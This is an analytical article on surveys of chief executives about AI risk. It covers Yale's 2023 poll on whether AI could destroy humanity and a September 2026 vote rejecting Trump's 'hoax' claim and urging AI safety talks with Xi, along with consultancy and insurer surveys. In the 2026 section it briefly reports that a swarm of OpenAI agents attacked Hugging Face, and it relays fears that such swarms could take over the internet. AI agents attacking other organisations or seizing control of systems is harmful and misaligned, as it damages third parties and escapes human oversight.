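# What surveys show about chief executives' views of AI risk and their expectations of government action

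## Who asks chief executives about AI risk, and what do the surveys measure?

Since 2023, pollsters have asked chief executives how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, whether governments should limit it, and whether they expect governments to do so. In the best-known poll, many executives said that AI poses a danger to humanity. In a September 2026 poll, most executives wanted President Donald Trump to raise AI safety with China, and most doubted that he would.

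Pollsters vary a lot in whom they reach and how they word their questions, and both affect how much the answers reveal. Some figures come from quick votes at business meetings, and others from long questionnaires that research bodies and consultancies send to hundreds or thousands of executives. A few figures that circulate alongside these come from risk specialists, who assess hazards rather than run companies.

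### Votes at closed meetings

An event poll is a short anonymous vote among the people attending a meeting, with no attempt to sample executives at large. The event polls that made news about AI came from the Chief Executive Leadership Institute, a nonprofit that Professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld runs at the Yale School of Management. He founded it in 1989, according to Yale Daily News (2021), and it holds six forums a year for the heads of major companies: three in New York, two in Washington and one in New Haven. He also convenes mayors and university presidents, and calls extra meetings at short notice in response to political events. *Sorry About the President* (Gillespie, 2018) reported on the 94th summit, in December 2018. By September 2025 the institute had reached its 155th gathering, an average of about nine a year since then.

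Attendance is by invitation. Debra Spark's *The go-to guy for CEOs*, in Yale's alumni magazine, describes the December 2024 summit, which brought some 200 people to a Manhattan ballroom. They included the heads of IBM, Merck and Nordstrom, but also current and former federal officials, economists, academics and media leaders. Sonnenfeld led a seven-hour session, showing data and film clips and calling on people by name, and the audience answered his poll questions through the day on devices at every seat. Guests from politics and the press would therefore have been able to vote too. He runs online meetings in much the same way. At one in January 2022, he used polls inside the video call to steer the discussion (Yale Daily News, *SOM professor’s summit draws 100 university presidents, CEOs*, 2022). The polls are partly a moderator's tool for prompting debate, so the questions are blunt.

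The Washington forum of September 2025 is a good example of the format because the business magazine Chief Executive printed many of the questions with their answer options (*At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies*). One yes-or-no question was whether American capitalism could compete successfully with China's state-led economy in the race to develop AI. Most of the others were also yes-or-no, and none of the printed options was "don't know". The magazine, for which Sonnenfeld writes a column, called the exercise "informal polling", which seems fair.

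*Behind closed doors, our top CEOs say Trump is bad for business* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) describes the forum as a discussion under the Chatham House rule, which lets people report what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. The two organisers could therefore quote whole paragraphs from "one CEO of a major U.S. manufacturing company" without naming anyone. The anonymous vote also lets executives register an opinion without voicing it, even to the others present.

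Executives appear to value anonymity. *Chief Executive* reported that those whom Sonnenfeld questioned directly about the president's policies at the same forum were circumspect, and many praised the president, while the anonymous votes went heavily against his economic policies. *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an article on the Indonesian news site jabarpos.id that relays Wall Street Journal reporting on the September 2026 meeting, explains that many of those present were reluctant to speak publicly for fear of falling out with the Trump administration. The Yale economist Andrew Metrick told Yale Daily News that signing a joint statement after the 2020 election made it less risky for each chief executive to speak out. An anonymous vote removes nearly all of that risk, but it also means that nobody has to stand by their answer afterwards.

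The results reach the public mostly through the press. In June 2023 Sonnenfeld gave the figures from an online summit exclusively to CNN, and other outlets, including Fortune (2023), then repeated CNN's report (Egan, *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*). The organisers, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024), wrote up the June 2024 online summit themselves in *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors*. Sonnenfeld presented the poll results from the December 2024 summit on CNBC the day after it took place.

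Published accounts of the same vote sometimes differ. *Chief Executive* reported that 71 percent of executives in a September 2025 vote said tariffs had hurt their businesses, while Sonnenfeld and Henriques put the share at two-thirds. In September 2026, executives voted on whether Trump was wrong to dismiss catastrophic AI danger as a hoax. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, described this as a vote that AI safety threats were real. The two are close, but the executives were voting on Trump's position and not directly on the technology.

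Donations fund most of the institute's work. Siviq's *The Chief Executive Leadership Institute*, a profile based on the nonprofit's tax filing for July 2024 to June 2025, lists about $2.65 million in contributions and grants, compared with $40,000 in programme fees and $233,000 in investment income. The institute spent about $1.1 million on conferences and granted $762,000 to the Yale School of Management. Sonnenfeld received no pay from the institute. The profile does not name the donors, so it does not show whether the companies whose heads attend the meetings also help fund them.

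Sonnenfeld told Spark that the gatherings are "completely non-commercial" and have no political agenda. Unlike several of the sponsors below, the institute does not use its polls to sell consulting or insurance. But its president publishes about a hundred opinion pieces a year, alone or with colleagues, including some that attack the politician the polls ask about. This political writing and the small, invited audience limit how far the results generalise.

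### Questionnaires and their sponsors

Large executive surveys reach more people, and their organisers usually repeat them every quarter or year. The Conference Board, a research organisation that companies pay to join, has surveyed chief executives since 1999 and later added other members of the "C-suite", a company's most senior managers. For the 2026 edition, 1,732 executives, including 771 chief executives, answered anonymously between 10 October and 24 November 2025. Members get research and a place to meet, so a report such as *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* is close to being the product the organisation sells.

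Accounting and consulting firms use their surveys of chief executives to promote their services. PwC has run its Global CEO Survey 29 times. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026), an article based on the latest edition, reports that only about half of companies have formalised their approach to AI risk. It then recommends a "Responsible AI" governance framework and gives contact details for three partners, who work in risk services, internal audit and AI trust. EY also surveys chief executives and sells advice on AI. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026), produced with the New York Stock Exchange, is based on answers from 415 chief executives. Oliver Wyman sells advice to chief executives, and the exchange sells listings to their companies. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting at Davos, gets much of its money from corporate members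 and partners. Its Executive Opinion Survey covers threats to the respondent's country rather than to the respondent's firm.

A sponsor's commercial interest doesn't make a survey's answers false, but it probably has the most influence on which questions are asked. A firm that sells risk management has much more reason to ask whether companies manage AI risk than whether AI might kill everyone.

Insurers' surveys are easy to mistake for surveys of business leaders because large companies issue them and the business press covers them. For the 2023 edition of its Future Risks Report, which the insurance trade publication Carrier Management covered, the French insurer AXA surveyed almost 3,500 risk experts in 50 countries, as well as the general public. It asked about AI as a possible existential threat, the readiness of public authorities and companies, and a pause in research. These topics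 are much closer to those of the Yale polls than to those in the consultancies' questionnaires. But the experts assess hazards for a living, so they can be expected to report some. AXA also sells cover against risk, and its chief executive, Thomas Buberl, said in an interview about the findings that insurers would need to play a larger role.

### Risk to whom?

The summary "AI is a top risk, executives say" could describe surveys about either catastrophic risk or business risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI harms a whole society or humanity, up to human extinction. Business risk is the chance that AI harms a company or its industry, for example through failed investment, new competitors, cyberattacks or legal liability.

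Two surveys asked executives about different kinds of harm from AI. At Yale's 2023 summit, according to Egan, chief executives chose between saying that AI could potentially destroy humanity in five years, that it could do so in ten years, and that this could never happen and they were "not worried". The Conference Board asked which societal, demographic or technological shifts executives expected to "negatively impact their business in 2026". The list included AI, political polarization and climate events.

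An executive could be alarmed in answering one question and unconcerned in answering the other. An executive who thinks AI may end civilisation in 2033 need not expect it to hurt sales next year, and one who has just spent heavily on software that does not work may well name AI as a threat to the business while finding talk of extinction silly. The Conference Board interprets its survey answers as concern about business problems, which it attributes to uneven returns on investment, skills gaps, data governance and changing regulation.

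The Yale polls present government action as a possible remedy for the danger, whereas The Conference Board listed "evolving AI regulation and governance requirements" among the outside factors that could hurt a company. A large survey can therefore record concern about both AI and AI rules from the same people in the same year without contradiction.

### What governments should do and what they will do

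Questions about government are similarly either about preferences (what a government should do) or expectations (what it will do). The September 2026 poll had one of each. According to jabarpos.id, participants voted on whether Trump should raise cooperation with China on AI safety guidelines and whether he would push for such shared limits.

It is useful to survey executives on both what they expect governments to do and what they want them to do. An executive who predicts that a government will do nothing might be dismayed or relieved, and an expectation question alone cannot show which. A preference question alone cannot show whether people expect the policy they favour, since they may think it has no chance of being adopted. AXA's question about whether public authorities are ready for AI measures neither expectation nor preference, because it concerns what governments are able to do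 now. An expert could think them unready and still expect them to legislate next month.

Events can prove an executive's expectation wrong, but not a preference. Sonnenfeld and Henriques report that at a forum in March 2025, nearly three-quarters of the executives predicted that peace talks then under way in Saudi Arabia would produce an agreement between Russia and Ukraine within six months, but no agreement came. Preferences are also easy to express, particularly when the policy is vague. Pollsters and the press often use "guardrails" for limits or safety rules on AI of any kind, whether binding or voluntary, so of two executives who favour guardrails, one may have in mind a licensing law and the other a page of principles.

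The table sets out the main surveys by subject.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Number | Subject of the AI questions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale online summit | June 2023 | Chief executives | 119 | Catastrophic risk; commercial opportunity | Egan |
| Yale forum, Washington | September 2026 | Executives at the meeting | Dozens attended | Catastrophic risk; government (preference and expectation) | jabarpos.id |
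| C-Suite Outlook 2026 | October–November 2025 | Senior executives worldwide | 1,732, of whom 771 chief executives | Business risk, including the burden of AI regulation | The Conference Board |
| 29th Global CEO Survey | 2026 edition | Chief executives | Not stated | Returns on AI; companies' own handling of AI risk | PwC |
| Future Risks Report | 2023 | Risk specialists in 50 countries | Almost 3,500 | Catastrophic risk; government readiness; a pause in research | Carrier Management |

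### Chief executives who build AI and those who buy it

Few of the executives in these surveys run frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The few people who head those firms speak under their own names. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. In September 2026 he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Elon Musk joined them (Financial Express, *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’*, 2026). *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the United States and China to set the pace of AI development together.

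Most of the Yale respondents run other kinds of business, which buy AI or compete with firms that do. In 2023 they included Doug McMillon of Walmart and James Quincey of Coca-Cola, along with executives from pharmaceuticals, media and manufacturing. The companies at the 2026 meeting included the toolmaker Snap-on, the glassmaker Corning and Motorola Solutions.

Altman and Amodei have seen unreleased systems and the results of their own safety tests, but they could also gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the rules. Global Times accuses leading American technology firms of using talk of risk to raise barriers to entry. The head of a toolmaker has less to gain from a licensing regime for AI laboratories, but probably also has much less information about the risks. Alarm among such executives is decent evidence of how far the worry has spread in American business, but rather weak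 evidence of how dangerous AI is.

One executive at the 2026 meeting, Chris Layden, who runs the staffing company Kelly, spoke on the record. He said that the potential dangers of AI and the risk of losing to China both needed to be taken seriously, according to jabarpos.id, and he urged government and business to pay more attention to how AI would affect American jobs.

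## What did chief executives tell Yale in 2023 about AI and human survival, and has the answer changed?

Sonnenfeld asked the survival question at his institute's 134th summit, held online on 12 June 2023. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post by a past attendee, gives the summit's title as "Genuine Intelligence on Artificial Intelligence", with a subtitle about the reality behind "Vague Threats, Hopes, and Hype". Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports an audience of more than 250 leaders from business, media, government, academia and entertainment.

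Of these, 119 chief executives answered the survey, according to Egan's report for CNN. Eight percent said AI could destroy humanity in five years, and 34 percent said it could do so in ten. The other 58 percent said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". If all 119 voted on this question, about 10 chose five years, 40 chose ten years and 69 chose never, so the widely reported "42% of CEOs" were roughly 50 people.

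The vote took place weeks after Altman and other AI leaders signed the statement on extinction risk, when the business press was covering AI heavily. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, counted more than 200 Wall Street Journal headlines about AI in a single month. Many of the executives' answers probably reflected recent news coverage more than careful thought about the danger.

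### What the question asked

None of the main accounts prints the question in full, but it was probably close to "When could AI potentially destroy humanity?" Chief Executive put "destroy humanity" in quotation marks and Egan did the same with "not worried", so both phrases are probably Yale's own. Egan also wrote that AI "could potentially" destroy humanity. Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues (2023), who ran the poll, used the same two words for its result in *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators*.

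The phrase "could potentially" covers even very small chances. An executive who put the chance of extinction by 2033 at one in a thousand could honestly choose "ten years", and so could one who put it at one in two. The 42 percent therefore measures how many executives accepted that extinction was possible within a decade, not how likely they thought it was.

Some of the coverage lost this distinction. Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* presented a possibility as a forecast in its headline and opening sentence, then returned to "could" a few lines later. Chief Executive wrote that 42 percent "expected it might" happen, which is between a possibility and a forecast. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, kept the "could" but added fear, although neither of the two answers that make up the 42 percent, as Egan reported them, mentions a feeling.

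The 58 percent is no easier to interpret. As reported, their answer combined a prediction that it could never happen with a statement that they were not worried. Executives who thought AI might threaten humanity in 2060, or who had no idea, had no accurate option. They had to choose a date that was too early, choose a "never" they did not believe, or skip the question. I would guess that more of them chose "never", because it came with the reassuring words, but no published evidence settles this.

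The executives' reasons are also missing. Sonnenfeld and Tian quote more than a dozen of the chief executives who took part, on subjects from drug discovery to coffee machines, and none of them mentions a danger to humanity. The best-known argument for "never" that week came from outside the meeting. Taylor reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called the idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris. LeCun accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but argued that this was many years off and that people would not build a system they had found to be unsafe. The 58 percent who answered "never" could include both executives who agreed with him and executives who had never considered the matter.

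### Two accounts of the catastrophe vote

A second question dealt with catastrophe more generally, and the published reports of the answers contradict each other. According to Egan, 42 percent of the chief executives said that the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58 percent said that it was not. Chief Executive magazine reported a split over whether AI could have catastrophic implications, "with 42 percent saying yes and 58 percent saying no". The two reports therefore disagree about whether most of the executives took the danger seriously.

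Egan's version is better supported. Yale gave CNN the results directly, and Egan describes two matching questions, which asked whether AI's potential catastrophe was overstated and whether its potential opportunity was. Chief Executive also used the word "overstated" for the opportunity question and reported the same figure as Egan. If the catastrophe question had the same form, 42 percent answered "yes, overstated". A reporter who noted only "catastrophe: 42 yes, 58 no" could easily have reversed the meaning later.

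The magazine's version has some support, though, because it fits the answers to the survival question, where 42 percent saw a possible end to humanity and 58 percent were not worried. If Egan's version is right and the same people voted on both questions, at least 16 percent of them (58 plus 58, minus 100), or about 19 people, said both that the catastrophe was not overstated and that AI could never destroy humanity. Those answers look odd together but may be consistent, since "catastrophe" can cover mass unemployment or a collapse of trust in information, and an executive might expect either without expecting extinction.

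Sonnenfeld's articles from that month do not settle the conflict. Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues repeat the 42 percent from the survival question but leave out the vote on catastrophe. According to the blog post, which relays Yale's executive summary of the summit, most chief executives thought the hype about AI was not overstated, but "hype" could refer to either its promise or its danger. Until someone publishes the original slide, Egan's reading is the one to use, with a caveat. The conflict does not affect the survival figures, because both reports agree on them.

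### Enthusiasm in the same room

The executives agreed much more about the benefits. Only 13 percent thought AI's potential opportunity was overstated. The table gives the published results of the 2023 poll, with the questions paraphrased.

| Question in June 2023 | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| When could AI potentially destroy humanity? | Five years 8%; ten years 34%; never, "not worried" 58% | Egan |
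| Is AI's potential catastrophe overstated? | Yes 42%; no 58% (disputed) | Egan |
| Is AI's potential opportunity overstated? | Yes 13%; no 87% | Egan; Chief Executive |
| Which field will AI transform most? | Healthcare 48%; professional services and IT 35%; media and digital 11% | Egan |
| Which part of your own business could AI transform most? | Customer service 31%; staffing and workforce 25% | Sonnenfeld and Tian |
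| Is your business underinvesting in AI? | Yes 71% | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |
| Will generative AI be more transformative than the internet, the car, the aeroplane or refrigeration? | A majority said no | Sonnenfeld and colleagues |

If the same people answered each question, at least 29 percent said both that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and that the opportunity it offered was not overstated. At least 13 percent said both that it could destroy humanity and that their own business was spending too little on it. These answers are compatible. An executive may believe that AI carries a small chance of disaster and that her company will lose customers if it falls behind, and one company's spending has little effect on the chance of disaster. The overlap is a reason not to assume that the 42 percent who said AI could destroy humanity all wanted it stopped.

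Sonnenfeld's comments on the result changed within about two weeks. He first told Egan that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". By 28 June he and his co-authors were complaining that the press had "seized upon these alarmist concerns" and overshadowed their account of how companies were using AI. The complaint is weakened by the fact that Sonnenfeld gave CNN the figures himself, but it has some merit because the coverage concentrated on one blunt question out of at least seven.

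He also sorted the people arguing about AI into five camps: curious creators, euphoric true believers, commercial profiteers, alarmist activists and advocates of global governance. This classification is his own, not a result of the vote, and he gave no figures for how many chief executives belonged to each camp.

### What the participants said about regulation

The published results of the 2023 poll include no vote on whether governments should regulate AI. The only surviving evidence is a record of who spoke, in which politicians and investors said more about regulation than the serving chief executives did.

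Chief Executive reported that the lawmakers on the call, including Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Ro Khanna, agreed that AI needed regulation but not on what form it should take. Blumenthal wanted a commission with the power to license AI, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. He also called for "a kind of nutrition label" and watermarks so that people could recognise AI-generated material. Khanna was less worried about jobs than many others. According to the blog post, he argued that predictions that technology would displace workers en masse had not come true.

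Steve Case, who founded AOL, was more concerned with competition. He said the big AI providers were letting start-ups build on their models for now, but that dominant platforms had tended to shut such partners out once they had won. He therefore wanted the law to guarantee open access. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who later turned against the company, saw the same race for monopoly and warned businesses not to believe the hype. Both were talking about market power and careless products, not extinction.

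Of the chief executives Sonnenfeld and Tian quoted, only Thomas Wilson of the insurer Allstate discussed rules. He noted that each American state regulates insurance separately, which would make AI rules for his industry even more complicated, and he proposed that people should own their digital identities, including their faces, voices and data. Yale's summary, as relayed in the blog post, refers to "many" business leaders who saw a need for regulation. That may well be accurate, but it leaves unclear how many there were and whether the 42 percent who thought AI could destroy humanity were among them.

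### Yale's polls in 2024 and 2025

On 11 June 2024, the institute held another online summit, for the fiftieth anniversary of the internet. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* gives three results from an audience of 200 chief executives. Eighty-five percent favoured stronger government regulation of social media platforms. Everyone who voted supported the proposed Kids Online Safety Act. And 96 percent thought Congress should revisit Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

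None of these votes was about AI, so they don't fully support the magazine's opening claim that an overwhelming number of chief executives wanted a fresh look at how "these technologies," including AI, are governed. Executives who want Facebook to answer for its users' posts may want the same for AI companies, but there is no report that anyone asked them.

When the discussion turned to AI, Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, wanted developers to test AI systems and build in guardrails before anyone connected them to water supplies, pipelines or railways. Tom Bossert, who had advised Trump on homeland security in his first term, replied that the existing cybersecurity rules were raising companies' costs without making them safer. McNamee told the chief executives on the call "to pause", meaning they should hold off using AI in their own companies. Sonnenfeld and Tian's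 account of the same summit concentrated on how companies were using AI and gave no poll figures on its risks.

In June 2025, Sonnenfeld's institute gathered more than 150 chief executives, and the published poll question was about AI investment. Of those polled, 60 percent did not believe that AI hype had led to overinvestment, and the other 40 percent had concerns, according to Fortune (2025). The article briefly mentions "safety fears" among the executives but gives no number. These results don't show that executives had cooled on AI since 2023, when 71 percent thought their businesses were underinvesting in it, because the 2023 question was about the respondent's own company and the 2025 question was about AI investment in general. An executive can think that the technology giants are spending too much and her own company too little.

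The AI question at the Washington forum in September 2025 was whether American capitalism can compete with China's system. Chief Executive reported that 73 percent said yes and 27 percent said no. Sonnenfeld and Henriques presented this as confidence in the American system, and also described the executives' dislike of Trump's interventions in it, such as the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. "Can compete" is easier to accept than "will win", and the question did not cover safety, so an executive could vote yes and also believe that the winner of the AI race might lose control of what it had built.

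I have found no repeat of the survival question. The closest was the September 2026 poll, in which executives voted on whether Trump was wrong to call catastrophic danger a hoax, but that question gave no time frame and did not mention the end of humanity. It is quite possible that the survival question was asked again and not reported. The institute held 21 more gatherings between June 2023 and September 2025, by its own numbering, and the press printed only some of the questions. Even for the well-covered September 2025 forum, Chief Executive's list left out a result that the business news site Quartz reported, that nearly 70 percent thought Trump was "giving in" to China over the sale of TikTok.

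The only result is from 2023, so it can't show whether opinion has changed. Chief executives may have grown more frightened since then, as AI systems became far more capable, or they may have become used to the idea. Finding out would require asking a similar group the same question, preferably letting them give a later date and a probability.

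## What did executives polled in Washington in September 2026 say about AI danger and talks with China?

Yale's next reported vote on catastrophic risk was on 15 September 2026, after several days of public argument about how dangerous AI had become. The week before, a researcher had quit Anthropic because he thought the AI race was unsafe for humans. A colleague then put the chance that AI would end humanity in the near future at more than 10 percent, according to ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*.

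On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. His two main reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, and that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Sam Altman agreed with him that weekend, writing that American competitive pressure could not justify "recklessness" and that the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination".

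Trump replied on Monday 14 September, posting that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He argued that limits would please only China, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump grouped the AI warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

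The executives voted the next day, so the poll recorded their immediate reaction to a presidential outburst.

### The meeting and its results

The executives were polled at the CEO Caucus, Sonnenfeld's twice-yearly meeting in Washington. As at his other gatherings, the guests included many people who do not run companies. Roytburg (2026), in *Nancy Pelosi and Mike Pence shared an emotional embrace*, names former vice president Pence and former House speaker Pelosi, who both received awards for public service. She also names former House Democratic leader Dick Gephardt and former cabinet secretaries Carla Hills and Sylvia Mathews Burwell. No published account reports whether the politicians, scholars and journalists in the room voted alongside the executives.

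There are two accounts of the poll. Diane Brady, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, attended the meeting and published the figures the next morning in her newsletter, under the title *CEOs are still betting on the leadership trait AI can't replace* (Brady, 2026). The other account is from the Indonesian site jabarpos.id, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the meeting. The two accounts give the same figures for two of the questions but appear to contradict each other on the third.

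| Question, paraphrased | Brady | jabarpos.id, relaying The Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Is Trump right that it is a hoax? | 93% disagreed with his post that AI warnings are a hoax | 93% said he was wrong to call catastrophic danger a hoax |
| Should he take the subject up with Xi Jinping? | 88% said he should address AI safety with Xi | 88% said he should raise cooperation with China on AI safety guidelines |
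| What will he do? | 74% thought he would address it | About three quarters expected that he would not push for shared limits |

Neither account includes the questions or the number of votes. According to jabarpos.id, dozens of executives attended. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) reported that Yale surveyed 70 executives at the caucus a year earlier. If a similar number voted in 2026, 93 percent would be about 65 people and 88 percent about 62, and one vote would change each result by more than a percentage point.

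The size of the majority on the first question surprised Sonnenfeld, according to jabarpos.id. He told the Journal that the feeling was that the threat was real. Executives also called for more discussion of how to prevent harm from AI, in the formal sessions and in conversations afterwards. The White House had not responded to a request for comment.

### Rejecting the word "hoax"

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so an executive who thought Amodei was sincere but badly mistaken would have had good reason to say that Trump was wrong. Trump did seem to mean deception, since he also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. His adviser David Sacks had made a similar accusation, attributing AI alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Basu. The 93 percent who said Trump was wrong therefore include everyone who rejected the conspiracy theory, whatever they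 thought of the danger.

In his post, Trump dismissed AI taking over the world, AI destroying humanity and "all other things bad". Someone who thought extinction was science fiction but expected cyberattacks or mass unemployment would still have disagreed with the post. After the attack on Hugging Face, it was hard to maintain that nothing bad could happen. The vote is therefore better evidence of concern about catastrophe if Yale's question referred only to catastrophic danger, as jabarpos.id reports, than if it referred to the whole post, as in Brady's version.

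Fortune's two accounts of the mood in the room describe different worries. Brady wrote of "fears of rogue agents" that crossed political lines. Roytburg described anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and markets, and about the war in Iran and relations with China. Both may be accurate, but the poll cannot show which worries led people to vote as they did.

Chris Layden of Kelly was concerned with both kinds of harm. He told the Journal that the United States had long needed a comprehensive strategy to prepare its workforce for AI, and he wanted that strategy to build workers' trust in a technology that could make them more productive. His company places people in jobs, so he has an interest in the subject. He rejected "hoax" but still wanted workers to use more AI.

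The vote did not measure how likely executives think a catastrophe is, and the rise from 42 percent in 2023 to 93 percent does not show that alarm has more than doubled. An executive could believe that humanity will survive and still think that the warnings are honest or that lesser disasters are likely, so many of those who answered "never" in 2023 could have voted against Trump in 2026 without changing their minds.

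The remaining 7 percent did not necessarily think AI was safe. Some may have agreed with Trump, who said on the call with Huang that "we have to be careful" and do things "prudently", but that this did not mean stopping an industry, according to ITPro. Others may have suspected, like some of the experts ITPro mentions, that the warnings were meant to promote Anthropic before it sold shares to the public or to hold back its competitors.

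### Wanting the subject raised

The 88 percent result is more useful for policy because it concerns something a president could do the following week. But the two accounts describe different requests. A president could "address AI safety" with Xi by complaining about Chinese laboratories. Raising cooperation on safety guidelines means proposing joint work, although the guidelines can be voluntary and very general.

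Neither version mentions a treaty, a pause in development or inspections of data centres. Executives who agreed that Trump should bring up the subject may have disagreed about all the steps between a conversation and a treaty, such as a hotline for accidents or common methods of testing. In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" and that Trump and Xi needed only to use the summit to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries. The 88 percent would include any executives who wanted no more than that.

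An executive who opposed any limits on AI might also have voted for talks. David Sacks argued that China had already rejected a slowdown, and that the United States could not check whether China was keeping its promises. This is a strong objection to a pause, since a country that stopped while its rival secretly continued would lose its lead. It is a much weaker objection to talks, which require little sacrifice and do not depend on verification. On the day of the Yale vote, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Talks were therefore easier to imagine, and to vote for, than a slowdown.

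Executives can also support talks and still want to beat China. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and say the United States must protect its lead, while calling for cooperation on safety, according to the Associated Press.

The published results include no vote on Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, so it is unknown whether the executives agreed with him about pace. Some of them run companies that buy AI or supply the firms building it, and a slowdown could have cost them money. Stocks had slipped on the Monday morning at the prospect of a slower AI build-out, ABC News reported. In a survey of the public later that week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans generally wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

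If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 81 percent (93 + 88 − 100) both rejected "hoax" and wanted Trump to raise the subject with Xi. At least 5 percent rejected "hoax" but did not say he should raise it. They may have thought that talks with China were pointless, or that the time would be better spent on the war in Iran, then in its 200th day.

### Did the executives expect Trump to act?

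The two accounts give opposite pictures of what executives expected Trump to do. In Brady's account, executives wanted Trump to talk to Xi about AI safety, and about three quarters thought he would. In the version that jabarpos.id relayed, they wanted cooperation but had little hope of it.

Both could be right if Yale asked two separate questions, one about raising the subject and one about pressing for limits. In that case, executives would have expected Trump to mention AI safety but not to ask Xi to accept any restrictions. That was a sensible forecast in mid-September. Two days after the vote, the Associated Press reported that AI governance was likely to be on the agenda, while the experts whom Forlini cited thought the two leaders were unlikely to agree to a slowdown. The forecast also fits what happened next. The two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump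 then said he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

The other possibility is that Yale asked one question and somebody reversed the answer. This is a serious possibility because "74%" and "about three quarters" are so close. Published accounts of the 2023 vote on catastrophe also gave the same percentages with opposite meanings. Brady's account is supported by the fact that she was in the room, gave an exact figure and wrote in English. The Journal's result reached jabarpos.id through a translation, which could have lost a "not" or turned "raise the subject" into "push for limits". But jabarpos.id also contrasts the 88 percent with the executives' low optimism, and a translator is less likely to have invented that contrast than to have gotten a single word wrong. Brady's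 figure comes from one sentence in a newsletter, and she could have made a mistake too.

The evidence does not show which explanation is right. Brady's first-hand figure is the better one to use on whether Trump would bring up AI safety at all. The claim that executives expected him not to seek shared limits comes only from the relayed report, and it needs that caveat when repeated.

The choice of account makes a large difference to how many executives wanted something they did not expect to get. Taking the relayed figures first, suppose that 100 people answered both questions. Twelve did not say that Trump should raise cooperation with China. Even if all 12 were among the 75 who expected no push for shared limits, the other 63 wanted him to raise cooperation and expected no such push:

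88 + 75 − 100 = 63 percent.

The 63 percent overlap is a minimum, equal to about 44 of the roughly 70 voters. The overlap could be as high as 75 percent if everyone who expected no push also wanted the subject raised. The calculation assumes that the same people answered both questions, and the true minimum could be a point or two higher or lower because "about three quarters" is rounded.

By Brady's figures, 88 percent of the voters wanted Trump to address AI safety with Xi and 74 percent thought he would, so at least 62 percent (88 + 74 − 100) held both views. If everyone outside the 74 percent thought he would not, then between 14 and 26 percent of the voters, or roughly 10 to 18 people out of 70, wanted him to address it but expected him not to.

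If Yale asked two separate questions about what Trump would do, at least 49 percent of the executives (74 + 75 − 100) expected him to bring up AI safety but not to press for limits, and at least 37 percent (88 + 74 + 75 − 200) held both expectations and also wanted him to raise the subject.

Even the 63 percent were not necessarily disappointed in Trump, because an executive could favour cooperation on guidelines but oppose shared limits. No published account shows that Yale asked whether Trump should press for shared limits, as well as whether he would, so the number who were disappointed is unknown.

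## How much weight can polls of invited executives bear?

Although headlines presented the Yale results as the views of chief executives in general, they describe only the people who voted at Yale's meetings. The small number of votes is a weakness, but selecting voters by invitation is probably a bigger one.

### Margins of error and missing answers

A margin of error shows how far a poll might miss the true figure by chance when pollsters pick respondents at random. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In 2023, 42 percent of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, which gives:

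1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 119) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 points.

If Yale had drawn those 119 people at random from the heads of all large American companies, the true share would probably lie between 33 and 51 percent. For September 2026, assuming 70 votes, the margin would be about 6 points on the 93 percent who rejected "hoax" and 8 points on the 88 percent who wanted Trump to take up AI safety with Xi. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either majority if most chief executives disagreed. But Yale invited its guests, and these margins don't account for error from who was invited, who accepted and who voted.

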